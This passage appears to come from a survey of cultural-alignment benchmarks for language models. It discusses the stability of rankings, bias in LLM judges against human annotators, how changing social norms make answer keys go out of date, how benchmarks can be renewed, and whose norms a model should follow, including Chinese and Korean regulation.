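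Scores depended heavily on the model's role. Across both axes, models made the secular or emancipative choice 79.7% of the time when judging someone else and 57.3% when acting as an agent. Didenko and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure whether the models kept the same order across conditions. W is 1 when every condition ranks the models identically, but even random rankings agree to some extent, especially when only two are compared.

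| What changed | Rank agreement, emancipative axis | Rank agreement, secular axis | Average for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role (4) | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.25 |
| Topic (7) | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.14 |
| Language, English or Russian | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.50 |
| Sampling temperature (2) | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.50 |

The language and temperature comparisons covered only 11 of the models. All the rankings agreed more than chance would predict, but those for different roles were far from identical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but T-lite moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b from 4th to 18th on the secular one. Some of this movement may come from the scenarios, which also differed between roles.

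This shows that cultural scores aren't just random, at least for models at the extremes. But Didenko and colleagues used one prompt template throughout, so their result doesn't address the finding that wording changes a model's answers. They cite Mizrahi and colleagues, who found fairly weak rank agreement between templates, below 0.55, on 10 of 25 benchmark tasks.

A fixed order of options could also have made the rankings look more stable. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where software could identify which option counted towards the score, it was the second. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative in every role, topic and language. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but they no longer have the details needed to judge how small an effect the pilot could have detected.

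A stable ranking also may not help someone who wants to know which model best fits a country. Suppose 60% of a country's people would make the secular choice. In one role, model A makes it 55% of the time and model B 70%, so A is closer. In another role, both fall by 12 percentage points, to 43% and 58%. B is still more secular than A, but it is now closer to the country's 60%. If people's answers shifted by the same amount, A would remain closer, but nobody has asked people to respond to GYROval's scenarios.

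### How a judge reads a norm

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but an automated judge has to interpret free text. If a grading criterion is vague, the score depends partly on the judge's own interpretation of the norm.

Suppose an expert's criterion is "suggests a tactful way to decline the food", and the reply advises the guest to say "No thanks, I've just eaten." One judge might find this polite. Another might fail it because a guest in this invented country should also praise the cooking. If the tested model and the judge were trained on similar text, both may miss this custom, and the model will get a high score. Experts can reduce the risk by spelling out what counts as tactful, although they can't anticipate every reply.

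In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) compared judges with people from 12 countries on a different kind of norm, how an AI system should behave. Sixty annotators, five per country, each read 31 short scenes adapted to their country and decided whether the AI in each one showed a particular fault fully, partly or not at all. This gave 1,860 labels on 11 underlying questions.

One question was whether helping with a practical task endorses the belief behind it. In the Philippine version, a user attributes symptoms to *usog*, a folk explanation for illness. The AI rejects that explanation but helps the user log the symptoms for a doctor. Annotators everywhere tended to judge this kind of help leniently. They differed more over stereotyping, which majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria judged more strictly than majorities elsewhere. Only one of the 11 questions had the same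 majority answer in all 12 countries.

These differences aren't purely differences in norms, because each country's annotators read their own country's versions of the scenes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenes and supplied a reason for each possible answer. If it made the Pakistani scenes more blatant than the German ones, Pakistani annotators would look stricter even with identical standards.

### Judges agree with people who agree

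Four models then judged the same scenes. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to the human majority labels, with a weighted kappa of 0.633, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 0.631. Gemini gave the majority's exact answer 67.7% of the time. Ayad and colleagues found that the judges agreed most with annotators in the countries where annotators agreed most with each other. Agreement between annotators was highest in Nigeria (0.543) and Egypt (0.517) and lowest in India (0.132) and France (0.103).

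A judge may therefore do badly against French labels without misunderstanding French norms. When five annotators barely agree, another five could easily produce a different majority, so even a judge that always gave the country's majority answer would often disagree with the annotators' majority. Recruiting more annotators would help with this, but replacing the judge wouldn't.

High agreement with Nigerian labels is ambiguous too, because the judges may understand Nigerian standards well or the Nigerian scenes may have been clearer. Giving annotators in every country the same scenes would help separate these explanations, though some scenes would then be unfamiliar to many annotators.

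### Two panels and six judges

In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), five American and five mainland Chinese experts, all fluent in both cultures, rated the same 626 computer-generated images of food, fashion and architecture. Half the images showed American subjects and half showed Chinese ones. For each image, the experts answered an evaluative question on a five-point scale. Such evaluations can differ by culture. For example, convenience-store food suggests low quality to many Americans, but in mainland China it can suggest a fresh and reliable meal.

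Agreement was high within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was slightly negative (−0.12), and their average ratings differed by 1.77 points. Both groups recognised which culture the images came from, so they disagreed about what was good or appropriate. A benchmark that averaged all ten ratings would often have had an answer key that suited neither group.

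Six models then rated the images, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. The table shows their average distance from each group's ratings.

| Images | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American subjects | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese subjects | 1.83 | 0.94 |

Overall, the judge models' ratings were closer to the Chinese raters'. This might be because the models had absorbed Chinese norms, or because they rarely gave low ratings. Only 6% to 16% of each model's ratings were 1 or 2. Even on the 213 images that the Americans rated 2 or below on average, the models gave a 1 or 2 only 10% to 24% of the time.

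A lenient judge will appear aligned with whichever group gives higher ratings. If Americans rate a Chinese meal 2 and Chinese raters give it 4, a judge that gives almost everything a 4 will match the Chinese raters, but it will match the Americans on a dish where the ratings are reversed. This fits the table, since each group tended to rate its own culture's images higher and the judges were closer to the Americans on American images. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the overall lean depends on which items they chose.

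They argue that leniency isn't the whole explanation, because when they told the judges to answer as Americans, five of the six models' ratings of Chinese images were still closer to the Chinese group's. But the instruction only partly corrected the leniency. On images that Americans disliked, the share of low ratings rose to between 22% and 27% at best, so leniency could still explain some of the remaining lean. Asking judges which of two images is better would be a useful test, because they couldn't call both good.

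Showing the judges five rated examples didn't help either. They gave more 5s but no more low ratings, and on Chinese images they moved further from the American group. Examples from American and Chinese raters had similar effects. The developer's country made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. Their groups are small, and people fluent in both cultures probably disagree less than people who know only one. Still, a single figure for "agreement with humans" would have hidden the disagreement among the humans, which is the most important fact about these items.

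### Where graders disagree

Text graders can do well on average but still struggle with the most culturally difficult replies. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) used GPT-5 to grade models' written explanations of norms on four benchmarks, one based on NormAd. It compared GPT-5's grades on 400 replies with those of three trained annotators who used the same grading instructions. The annotators agreed with each other on whether a reply was correct at a kappa of 0.82, and with GPT-5 at 0.79. GPT-5's scores for finer qualities, such as whether a reply captured the meaning of a cultural symbol, correlated with the annotators' scores at 0.72 to 0.81.

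These are good results, but they mostly show that GPT-5 and the annotators applied the instructions the same way. One of the benchmarks covers 145 countries, and the three annotators can't know the customs of them all. They mostly compared a reply with a norm that somebody else had written. If that norm is wrong or out of date, the judge and the annotators can agree perfectly and both reward the wrong answer.

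Vo and Koyejo also examined the 78 replies (19.5%) on which GPT-5 and the annotators disagreed most. In 38% of these, the difficulty was a fine distinction between subgroups, such as whether a reply described the custom of a particular ethnic or religious community or only the national one. In another 32%, norms conflicted and the grader missed which one took priority. In 24%, length was mistaken for coherence.

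The last problem was fairly easy to reduce. Adjusting for length raised the correlation between GPT-5's coherence scores and the annotators' from 0.75 to 0.81. For subgroup distinctions, Vo and Koyejo combined several of the judge's gradings, which cut the variance by 28%. Repeated grading makes the judge more consistent, but it can't supply missing information about a minority's customs. The annotators also agreed least on these distinctions, with an alpha of 0.65. A benchmark maker would therefore do better to send such replies to members of the community concerned than to a fourth general annotator.

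## How should a benchmark handle norms that change?

An answer key that was right when researchers collected it can be wrong a few years later. Suppose a survey in 2018 found that 60% of a country's adults thought a guest should refuse the first offer of food, and the true figure is now 50%. A benchmark that still uses the 2018 survey will take points from a model that estimates 50% and give full marks to one that estimates 60%.

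How quickly a benchmark's answer key goes out of date depends on why people's answers change. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys of values and opinions that researchers have repeated since the 1980s, and there is no comparable record for table manners.

### Replacement, changes of mind and ageing

The slowest kind of change is generational replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Suppose 70% of people born before 1980 think a guest should refuse, 30% of those born later do, and nobody changes their mind. If 1.5% of adults die each year, all from the older group, and the same number of young people reach adulthood, the national figure falls by 0.6 percentage points a year (0.015 × 40), or six points in a decade.

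People can also change their minds at any age, often in response to events. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared answers to 56 World Values Survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. Argentinians' confidence in the courts changed around the time of the trials of the military dictatorship, and Japanese confidence in the armed forces changed as the forces were being restructured. An answer key on subjects like these could be wrong within a year or two.

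Ageing is different because it can change individuals' answers without changing the national figure. If people become stricter about manners as they get older, for example, the national figure stays the same as long as the mix of ages does.

The reason young people disagree with their elders matters for benchmarks with young crowd annotators. If they disagree because they belong to a new generation, an answer key made by annotators under 30 may resemble the country's future norms. If they will adopt their elders' views as they age, the key matches neither the country's current norms nor its future ones.

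Unfortunately, surveys can't fully separate these explanations, because anyone who knows a person's age and the current year also knows when that person was born. Suppose strictness falls by half a point for each later year of birth. Since birth year equals survey year minus age,

−0.5 × birth year = −0.5 × survey year + 0.5 × age

The same data therefore also fit a country where ageing makes people stricter while a general change of mood makes everyone more relaxed. The difference matters for a benchmark's answer key because generational change will probably continue for decades, while a change of mood could stop next year.

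Researchers still disagree about particular cases. *Public Support for Democracy in the United States Has Declined Generationally* reports that, after adjusting for age, each generation born after the 1940s has supported democracy less than the one before. But *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* argues that several earlier studies of American attitudes to abortion couldn't separate the effects of generation, period and age.

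Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey settle for a simpler comparison. They calculate the share of variation in answers that birth year alone explains, then divide it by the share explained when each generation's average can also change over time. A ratio near 1 suggests that any change came mainly through generational replacement. For Americans' views on homosexuality, the ratio was about 0.67, so many people must also have changed their minds.

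Most of the 56 answers changed little. Views on homosexuality changed the most consistently across countries. Answers on subjects that people find hard to discuss tended to change more through younger generations replacing older ones, although the effect wasn't large. Changes within generations mostly concerned child-rearing and confidence in institutions. The eight countries didn't include India, China or any Muslim-majority country.

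Norms on sensitive moral questions can change slowly at first and then quickly. Inglehart describes such a change in *Cultural Evolution*. In rich countries, support for gender equality and tolerance of gay people first grew gradually as younger generations replaced older ones. Once people saw the new norms as dominant, the pressure to conform began to favour them, and attitudes changed much faster. A benchmark maker who extrapolated from the first stage would have kept the old answer key too long.

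### Countries moving apart

A benchmark maker could correct an old answer key with a single adjustment if every country's norms were changing in the same direction at the same speed. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested whether countries have become more alike, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They measured how widely the national averages were spread in each survey wave for 40 questions, and found that the spread grew on 27 of them.

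Answers to questions about tolerance and obedience diverged most. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. An old answer key would therefore make Australians look stricter than they now are and Pakistanis more relaxed.

A country's wealth isn't a reliable guide to the correction either. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. But Jackson and Medvedev found that neighbouring countries have become more alike, so a recent survey from a neighbour might be more useful than one from a distant country with similar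 incomes.

Some of the larger figures may partly reflect the addition of many countries in later waves of the survey. The spread in views on homosexuality, for example, grew by 141% between the first wave and the last. In a fixed group of 33 countries, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no significant change after that. The finding of divergence holds up, but the pace has slowed, so the early decades may exaggerate how fast an answer key made today will go out of date.

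### What a majority label misses

Some changes in norms leave the most common answer the same. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that can capture such changes because its answer key is the full distribution of responses for each year. It has 10,360 pairs of dated questions on 72 countries, and each pair asks the same survey question about the same country in an older and a newer year. The responses come from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which repeats most of its topics about once a decade.

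One of the questions asked Bangladeshis whether having the army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country:

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

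The differences add up to a Wasserstein distance of about 0.76 steps, or a normalised distance of about 0.25 on this three-step scale. The share who called army rule good rose from 7% to 39%, but "very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a majority label would be the same in 1996 and 2018.

A four-of-five rule would hide the change in a different way. In a random sample of five Bangladeshis, at least four would have said "very bad" 53% of the time in 1996 but only 8% in 2018. So a new edition would usually have dropped the question just as Bangladeshis began to disagree about it.

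Saha and colleagues count a pair as shifted if the normalised distance is more than 0.03. The most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of shifted pairs and changed in 8.5% of stable ones. In the United States, for example, the most common view of conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs went from "not very strong" in 1987 to "strong" in 1992, but the pair counted as stable because the distance was 0.024.

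The 68.2% matters less if a benchmark tests only for the most common answer, because the old label is still correct in those cases. Most of the shifts were also fairly small. But a developer who wants a model to reflect how divided Bangladeshis are could not tell from the label that the answer key was out of date.

### Do models know that a country has changed?

Saha and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3, to estimate the percentage of people who chose each answer in each year. To avoid penalising a model for lacking knowledge of a country, they scored it only on the three quarters of question-country combinations where its knowledge was strongest. The table shows how often both estimates in a pair were within a distance of 0.10 of the survey. The last column shows the result if the model had given the same undated estimate for both years.

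| Change between the surveys | Pairs in the benchmark | Both close, with the year named | Both close, with one undated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 or less | 2,607 (25%) | 54% to 80% | 64% to 88% |
| 0.03 to 0.10 | 5,535 (53%) | 44% to 66% | 48% to 68% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 1,828 (18%) | 23% to 37% | 16% to 25% |
| 0.20 or more | 390 (4%) | 10% to 20% | 0% |

Models did worse as the change grew. Some of that is unavoidable for a model whose estimate for a country is fixed, since no single estimate can be close to two very different distributions. More surprisingly, ignoring the date worked better than taking it into account on the first two rows, which make up almost four fifths of the benchmark.

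In 80% to 87% of shifted pairs, both of a model's dated estimates were nearer to the same one of the two surveys. Each estimate was nearer to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15% of pairs. A model can fail this measure even if it gets the change right. Suppose support for a view rises from 40% to 46%, and a model estimates 48% and then 54%. It has the six-point rise right, but both estimates are nearer to 46%.

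Other results confirm that the models underestimate change. Depending on the model, the two estimates were identical in 10% to 56% of shifted pairs. When the estimates differed, they typically changed less than the survey results did. For large shifts, the models predicted the right direction in 82% to 94% of cases on family and life priorities, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality. An answer key on family life may therefore be a poor test of whether a model's estimates reflect changes in a country's politics.

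Daryani and colleagues found that four models placed 40 countries quite accurately on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They also tested whether the models could track those countries' movement across three or four waves of the World Values Survey. They asked for estimates first without a year and then for the year of each survey. They matched each undated estimate to the wave with the closest position on the map, then counted how many years that wave came before the country's latest survey.

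| Model | Average lag of undated estimates | Countries where the latest wave fitted best | Movement captured in ten countries with a clear direction (median) | Reversals reproduced, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% | 45% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | about 57% | 68% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | about 57% | 56% | 1 |

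The lags are easy to overinterpret because no wave is later than the latest one, so any error in a model's estimate can only lengthen the lag. A model that matched each country to one of its waves at random would be about 1.2 waves behind on average. Claude was 0.97 waves behind, with a margin of error that includes 1.2, and Gemini was 0.67 behind. Averaged over all the countries, every model's estimates fitted the latest wave best and older waves progressively worse, which is better evidence that the estimates reflect fairly recent norms.

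The models also predicted too little movement in countries that had moved. They captured 45% to 68% of the distance in the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, such as Germany, Thailand and Brazil, and 61% to 90% across all 36 countries with measurable movement. Choosing countries partly by their measured movement may have favoured those where survey error exaggerated the movement, which would explain part of the difference. In the four countries that had hardly changed, every model predicted more movement than the survey measured.

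Six countries had reversed direction: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model turned sharply at the right wave and covered at least half the surveyed distance around the turn. That happened in 4 of the 24 combinations of country and model. In 3 others, the model turned sharply but covered little of the distance. For Zimbabwe, Claude turned almost straight back at the right time but covered only 19% of the distance.

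### Testing the timing

Most of the 40 countries drifted towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get the general direction right by predicting that every country modernises. Daryani and colleagues used a shuffling test to check whether models also got the timing of each country's changes right.

Suppose a country becomes more secular between its first and second surveys, which moves it straight up the map, and more tolerant between its second and third, which moves it straight to the right. Agreement between a model's step and the country's step is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A model that predicts both steps in the right order scores 1. If we swap its two steps, each is at a right angle to the country's actual step, and the score falls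 to 0.

Another model predicts the same diagonal move for the country in both periods. It is 45 degrees off each time and scores a seemingly good 0.71. Swapping the periods leaves the score unchanged, so the model's predictions contain no information about the order of events. The timing signal is the score in the true order minus the average score after shuffling.

Gemini's timing signal was 0.123 and Claude's was 0.085, though Claude's margin of error only just excluded zero. GPT's 0.049 and Qwen's 0.003 weren't distinguishable from zero. Qwen had predicted the largest changes, so a model can predict a lot of change without getting the timing right. GPT also showed a signal among the 14 countries with four surveys, which have more surveys to shuffle. When Daryani and colleagues dropped the nine countries with incomplete data, only Gemini's signal remained.

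The test can't show whether models predict when a country's norms change faster, because the cosine ignores the length of each step. A country that always moves in the same direction gets the same score with its steps in any order, even if nearly all its change happened in one period. A weak signal therefore shows only that models are poor at predicting when a country changes direction.

### Which date should an undated answer match?

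Most benchmark questions don't mention a year. When a user asks whether to refuse food at a dinner tonight, the answer should describe current norms, and someone writing a novel set in 1996 can name the date. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) explicitly assume the present. They compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the last three waves of the World Values Survey and found that both models fitted the latest wave best. But they tested this only on countries that the models already fitted well. If they chose those countries using the latest wave, as their method suggests, the choice would have favoured that wave.

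A sensible default for an assistant is still hard to score, because even the latest survey records past views. Bangladesh's survey answers, for example, date from 2018, but a mass uprising toppled the government in 2024. We can't tell from those answers how Bangladeshis now feel about army rule, so when a model's answer differs from them, nobody can tell whether the model is wrong or the answer key is out of date.

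Factual benchmarks have the same problem in a simpler form. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked time-sensitive questions, such as which country has the most people, in five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the answers were out of date. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of these questions. These figures include some mistakes, since human checkers found that the software used to look up current answers was right about 90% of the time. Norms are harder to update than facts like India's population, because finding the current norm requires a new survey.

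Benchmark makers should probably put the survey year in every scored question. This makes the question fair, although it may not change the answer much. Saha and colleagues found that naming a year brought 20% to 44% of estimates closer to the survey and pushed a similar share further away. Benchmark makers could also ask the question without a year and report that result separately, since most users won't name a year.

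### Renewing the key

The easiest remedy is to publish the dates of the answers. An answer key drawn from "the latest wave" of the World Values Survey mixes Argentinian answers from 2017 with Indian answers from 2023, so part of the difference between the two countries may reflect six years of change. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), a paper on machine learning on networks, recommends giving each label both the period it describes and the earliest time it could have been available. For a cultural benchmark, the second date would help researchers judge whether a model could have seen the answers in training.

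Repeating the survey is the only way to find out what has changed, but repeating it every year is often wasteful. If a norm moves by 0.6 points a year, as in the example of generational replacement, two surveys of 1,000 people can't reliably detect the change until it reaches about 4.4 points, after about seven years. Detecting one year's change would take more than 50,000 people in each survey. For slow-moving norms, little is lost by waiting five years or more between surveys. After a revolution or a new law, a survey six months later may be more useful than the next three scheduled ones.

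Small groups of annotators can't be used to detect changes in norms. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a question, two randomly chosen groups of five will produce different majority labels 43% of the time, even if opinion hasn't changed. A new expert panel may also differ from the old one in taste or strictness. Asking some of the original members again would help to distinguish a change in norms from a difference between the panels.

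Anchor questions, which stay the same in every edition, make the editions comparable. Without them, a model's lower score on a new edition might only mean that the questions were harder. They can also reduce the number of survey answers a new edition needs. KorNAT collected roughly 876,000 answers to its 4,000 questions. At that rate, repeating 200 anchor questions would take about 44,000 answers, and a new edition could renew the rest of the answer key only if the answers to the anchor questions had changed.

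Keeping questions unchanged is difficult. Liu and colleagues found only 75 suitable questions common to the last three waves of the World Values Survey, and 48 common to the last four. In the latest wave, the survey's list of qualities for children grew from ten to eleven, but respondents could still choose no more than five. If everyone chose five and spread their choices evenly, the share of respondents choosing each quality would drop from 50% to about 45% without any change in values.

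Even identical words can change meaning. Signing a petition once meant writing your name on paper, often in front of a stranger, and now it may take one click. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of drift among the reasons to retire a benchmark. Anchor questions stay in use for so long that they tend to leak into training data, so benchmark makers should keep some private.

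San Joaquin and colleagues recommend planning a benchmark's retirement when creating it, and showing the version number wherever its name appears. The plan could include an expiry date, ideally a separate one for each topic, based on how fast answers have moved in the past and how small a difference the score has to detect. If two models differ by three points and the norm moves by 0.6 points a year, then after five years the answer key can't be used to tell which model is better. Inglehart's two stages are a reason to treat each expiry date as the latest acceptable one, and to check the anchors before then.

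When a new key appears, scores on the old one aren't comparable with it. In the guest example, suppose an older model estimated that 58% of people would refuse food and a newer one estimates 52%:

| | Error on the 2018 key (60%) | Error on the 2026 key (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model: 58% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Newer model: 52% | 8 points | 2 points |

If each model is scored only on the answer key from its own time, both are off by two points and there seems to have been no progress. On the 2026 key, the older model is off by eight points, so the newer one is clearly the better choice for someone who needs advice today. But that error doesn't mean the older model was bad at describing the country as it was in 2018. Publishing both models' errors on both keys would show which model is more accurate today and how well each described the country in its own time.

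Rescoring takes little work if researchers have saved the models' answers, as Daryani and colleagues did, and the questions haven't changed. Otherwise they have to run the old models again, which becomes impossible once a company withdraws them. Companies may also resist a new version because, as San Joaquin and colleagues point out, they have little reason to retire a benchmark on which their models do well, and replacing it disrupts leaderboards and past claims. One compromise is to report two scores, one on the anchor questions for comparison over time and one on the renewed questions for current use.

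### Could models change the norms they are scored on?

Daryani and colleagues mention in passing that language models, which hundreds of millions of people use daily, may be reshaping cultural norms. If so, a model's score could rise without any improvement in the model. Suppose a popular assistant tells everyone to accept food as soon as it is offered, and over ten years the share of people who think a guest should do so rises from 40% to 55%. The assistant's advice would then match the majority view, and the same advice would be marked correct under an updated answer key.

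No published study appears to have detected an effect of AI assistants on a country's norms, and such an effect would be hard to detect with ordinary surveys. Heavy users are probably younger and more urban than average, so they may already have different views about manners. A change over time could come from assistants, but also from television, migration or younger generations replacing older ones. Following the same people for several years and recording how much they use assistants would help, although those who start using one might have been changing anyway.

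An experiment could avoid that problem by randomly assigning people to one of two assistants that recommend different customs. This would show whether individuals follow the advice, but a norm also depends on what hosts and neighbours expect. To detect a change in the norm itself, researchers would have to assign whole towns to each assistant and survey the people there who never used one.

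## Who may decide which of a country's norms a model should follow?

Even an accurate, up-to-date answer key doesn't establish that a model should follow it. A good survey of opinions about marriage can confirm that most people in a country think parents should have a say in their children's marriages, but it can't confirm that a model serving that country should advise people accordingly. Someone may want a say in their own daughter's marriage and still not want a chatbot telling a stranger's daughter to obey her parents.

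A benchmark score makes it easy to go from describing a country's opinions to deciding what a model should advise. Suppose 70% of a country's adults think parents should have a say, and a model recommends consulting them in 40% of test cases. The developer then retrains the model to close the 30-point gap. That decision assumes that advice should match public opinion, but the survey didn't ask respondents whether it should.

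### From description to instruction

Lee and colleagues present KorNAT, the South Korean benchmark of social values, as a test of how well a model understands Korean values. But they go further, writing that a well-aligned model should reflect the nation's general opinions and that a model must incorporate social values before a country puts it to public use. Their example is a chatbot that helps with administrative matters or schoolwork, but they use it to show why a model needs common knowledge. A tax chatbot has to know Korean institutions, but it is much harder to argue that it should share Korean opinions.

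KorNAT's main test also asks for the model's own answer. When Lee and colleagues asked instead how someone from Korea would respond, GPT-4's average on the first of their three scores, the share of Koreans who gave the same answer, rose from 0.260 to 0.332. The lower score was therefore not due only to a lack of knowledge about Korean opinion. But asking how an American would respond also raised the score, to 0.309, so about two thirds of the gain was not specific to Korea.

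Even a benchmark without an answer key can encourage the assumption that a model should follow local norms. GYROval has no answer key, but Didenko and colleagues introduce it by describing a model whose judgments diverge from local expectations as a "critical failure mode". Divergence is a failure only if the model is supposed to follow those expectations.

### Advice about a marriage

The four main candidates for what a model should follow are the country's majority norm, the range of views in the country, the individual user's wishes, and a set of rights that no majority can override. We can compare them using the invented country where 70% think parents should have a say. A 24-year-old woman tells an assistant that her parents have chosen a man they want her to meet, and asks what to do. Later her father asks the same assistant how to get her to agree.

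| Position | Reply to the daughter | Reply to the father |
|---|---|---|
| National alignment | Meet him, and give your parents' opinion serious weight | Here is how families usually persuade a reluctant daughter |
| Pluralism | Some families here choose together, and in others the children decide alone | The same range, including parents who leave the choice to their children |
| Deference to the user | What do you want? Here is how to go about it | Here is how to make your case |
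| Limits set by rights | Any advice that leaves her free to refuse | Help with talking to her, but none with threats or deception |

The best argument for national alignment is that the daughter has to live among people who hold the norm. She could lose her home if she followed advice to ignore her parents, a risk that a Finn with a student grant would not face to the same degree. An unadapted model is not neutral either, since the models that Tao and colleagues tested answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The argument is strongest for public services, because the whole society pays for them. If a school's counselling chatbot treated every involved parent as a warning sign, most families would stop trusting it.

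However, public services normally follow the law, not opinion polls. If 70% of taxpayers thought single mothers deserved less help, a benefits office would still pay what the law provides. Laws result from elections and debate, and people can challenge them in court, whereas a benchmark's answer key goes through no such process. It is therefore easier to justify using majority norms to decide how a public chatbot addresses people than to decide what it advises them to do.

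Pluralists start from the other 30%. Oh and colleagues cite ChatGPT discussing gun control in terms of individual liberty, a recognisably American position, although many Americans put public safety first. They think a model should be able to explain the range of views within and between societies, even though testing for this costs more. The daughter might learn that plenty of families in her own country handle marriage differently. But somebody has to decide which views belong in the range, and whether to include one held by 2% of people. A list of opinions also doesn't answer her question about what to do.

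Deference to the user avoids these choices. OpenAI defends a version of it on grounds of autonomy and intellectual freedom, arguing that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The daughter knows her parents and will bear the consequences. She may well want them involved, and an assistant that assumed she needed rescuing would be as presumptuous as one that told her to obey. But her father is a user too, and an assistant that defers to every user will help him put pressure on her and also help her resist it.

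Rights are a better basis for answering the father's request. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free and full consent of both spouses, which rules out helping him threaten his daughter. The argument for such limits is that a majority's norm burdens some people more than others. Needing parental approval is a small burden for a woman who likes her parents' candidate, and a heavy one for a woman who loves another woman or a man of a different religion. One objection is that somebody has to interpret rights, and that governments wrote the declarations. This is a fair objection to a long and detailed list of rights, but it is weak against a requirement of consent, which leaves the daughter free to marry the man her parents chose. A larger limitation is that rights leave most of the daughter's question open, including whether she should go to the meeting.

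All four positions need an accurate description of the country. Even an assistant that defers entirely to the daughter should be able to tell her how her relatives and neighbours are likely to react. A benchmark can test for that knowledge without giving points for telling her to comply. The most defensible approach is probably to base the advice on her own aims, within the limits set by rights, and to treat the local norm as information about consequences. Public services sometimes have to choose one default for everyone, such as how formally to address people, and the majority's preference is a reasonable tiebreaker in those cases.

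### What governments require and fund

Didenko and colleagues write that national regulations and state-funded AI programmes increasingly require audits of how well models fit local norms. China and South Korea both test models for the public, but neither government's main test measures how well models match what most citizens think.

China has a national standard for generative AI services offered to the public, in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard supports the registration of services that can shape public opinion, though the translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts. Each provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and update it monthly. At least 90% of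 the model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks.

The first group of risks is content that violates "socialist core values", the official values promoted by the Communist Party. It covers subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, along with terrorism, pornography and ethnic hatred. The second group is discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief and gender. Both groups list what a model must not produce, so in form they are closer to limits set by rights than to national alignment. But the state chose the limits, and several protect the state rather than individuals.

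A provider can't pass just by making its model refuse difficult subjects, because the standard also calls for at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, culture, customs and ethnic groups. This test checks whether the model answers a question about wedding customs, but it doesn't check whether Chinese people would recognise the answer. One clause comes nearer to a majority norm by requiring providers to bring output closer to "mainstream perception". The standard's definitions don't include that term, so providers have to work out for themselves what the mainstream is.

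State agencies issued the standard, and the organisations that drafted it included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies helped write the rules and now write their own test questions. The instructions for building the question banks don't call for sampling the public.

South Korea's government has mostly acted as a funder. The science ministry supported KorNAT, and the Telecommunications Technology Association, which reviews datasets for the government, assessed its quality. Lee and colleagues describe the result as government approval, but it covers the quality of the dataset and is not an official decision that models should hold the opinions in it. One of KorNAT's makers worked at Naver, whose HyperCLOVA X was among the seven models tested, and the team discussed its plans with Naver, SK Telecom, LG and other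 developers. The companies had no direct control over the answer key because the public supplied the answers, but discussions at the planning stage can affect the topics and the scoring rules.

The ministry also runs a contest to choose national AI models. As of October 2026, three teams remained and the ministry planned to pick two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The contest is largely about capability and independence from foreign technology. A state agency's benchmark accounted for 15 of the 100 points in the second round. *Government* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) describes this benchmark as testing performance, safety and reliability in the context of Korean language and culture. It also covers mathematics and long documents, and only 0.7 points separated the best team from the worst.

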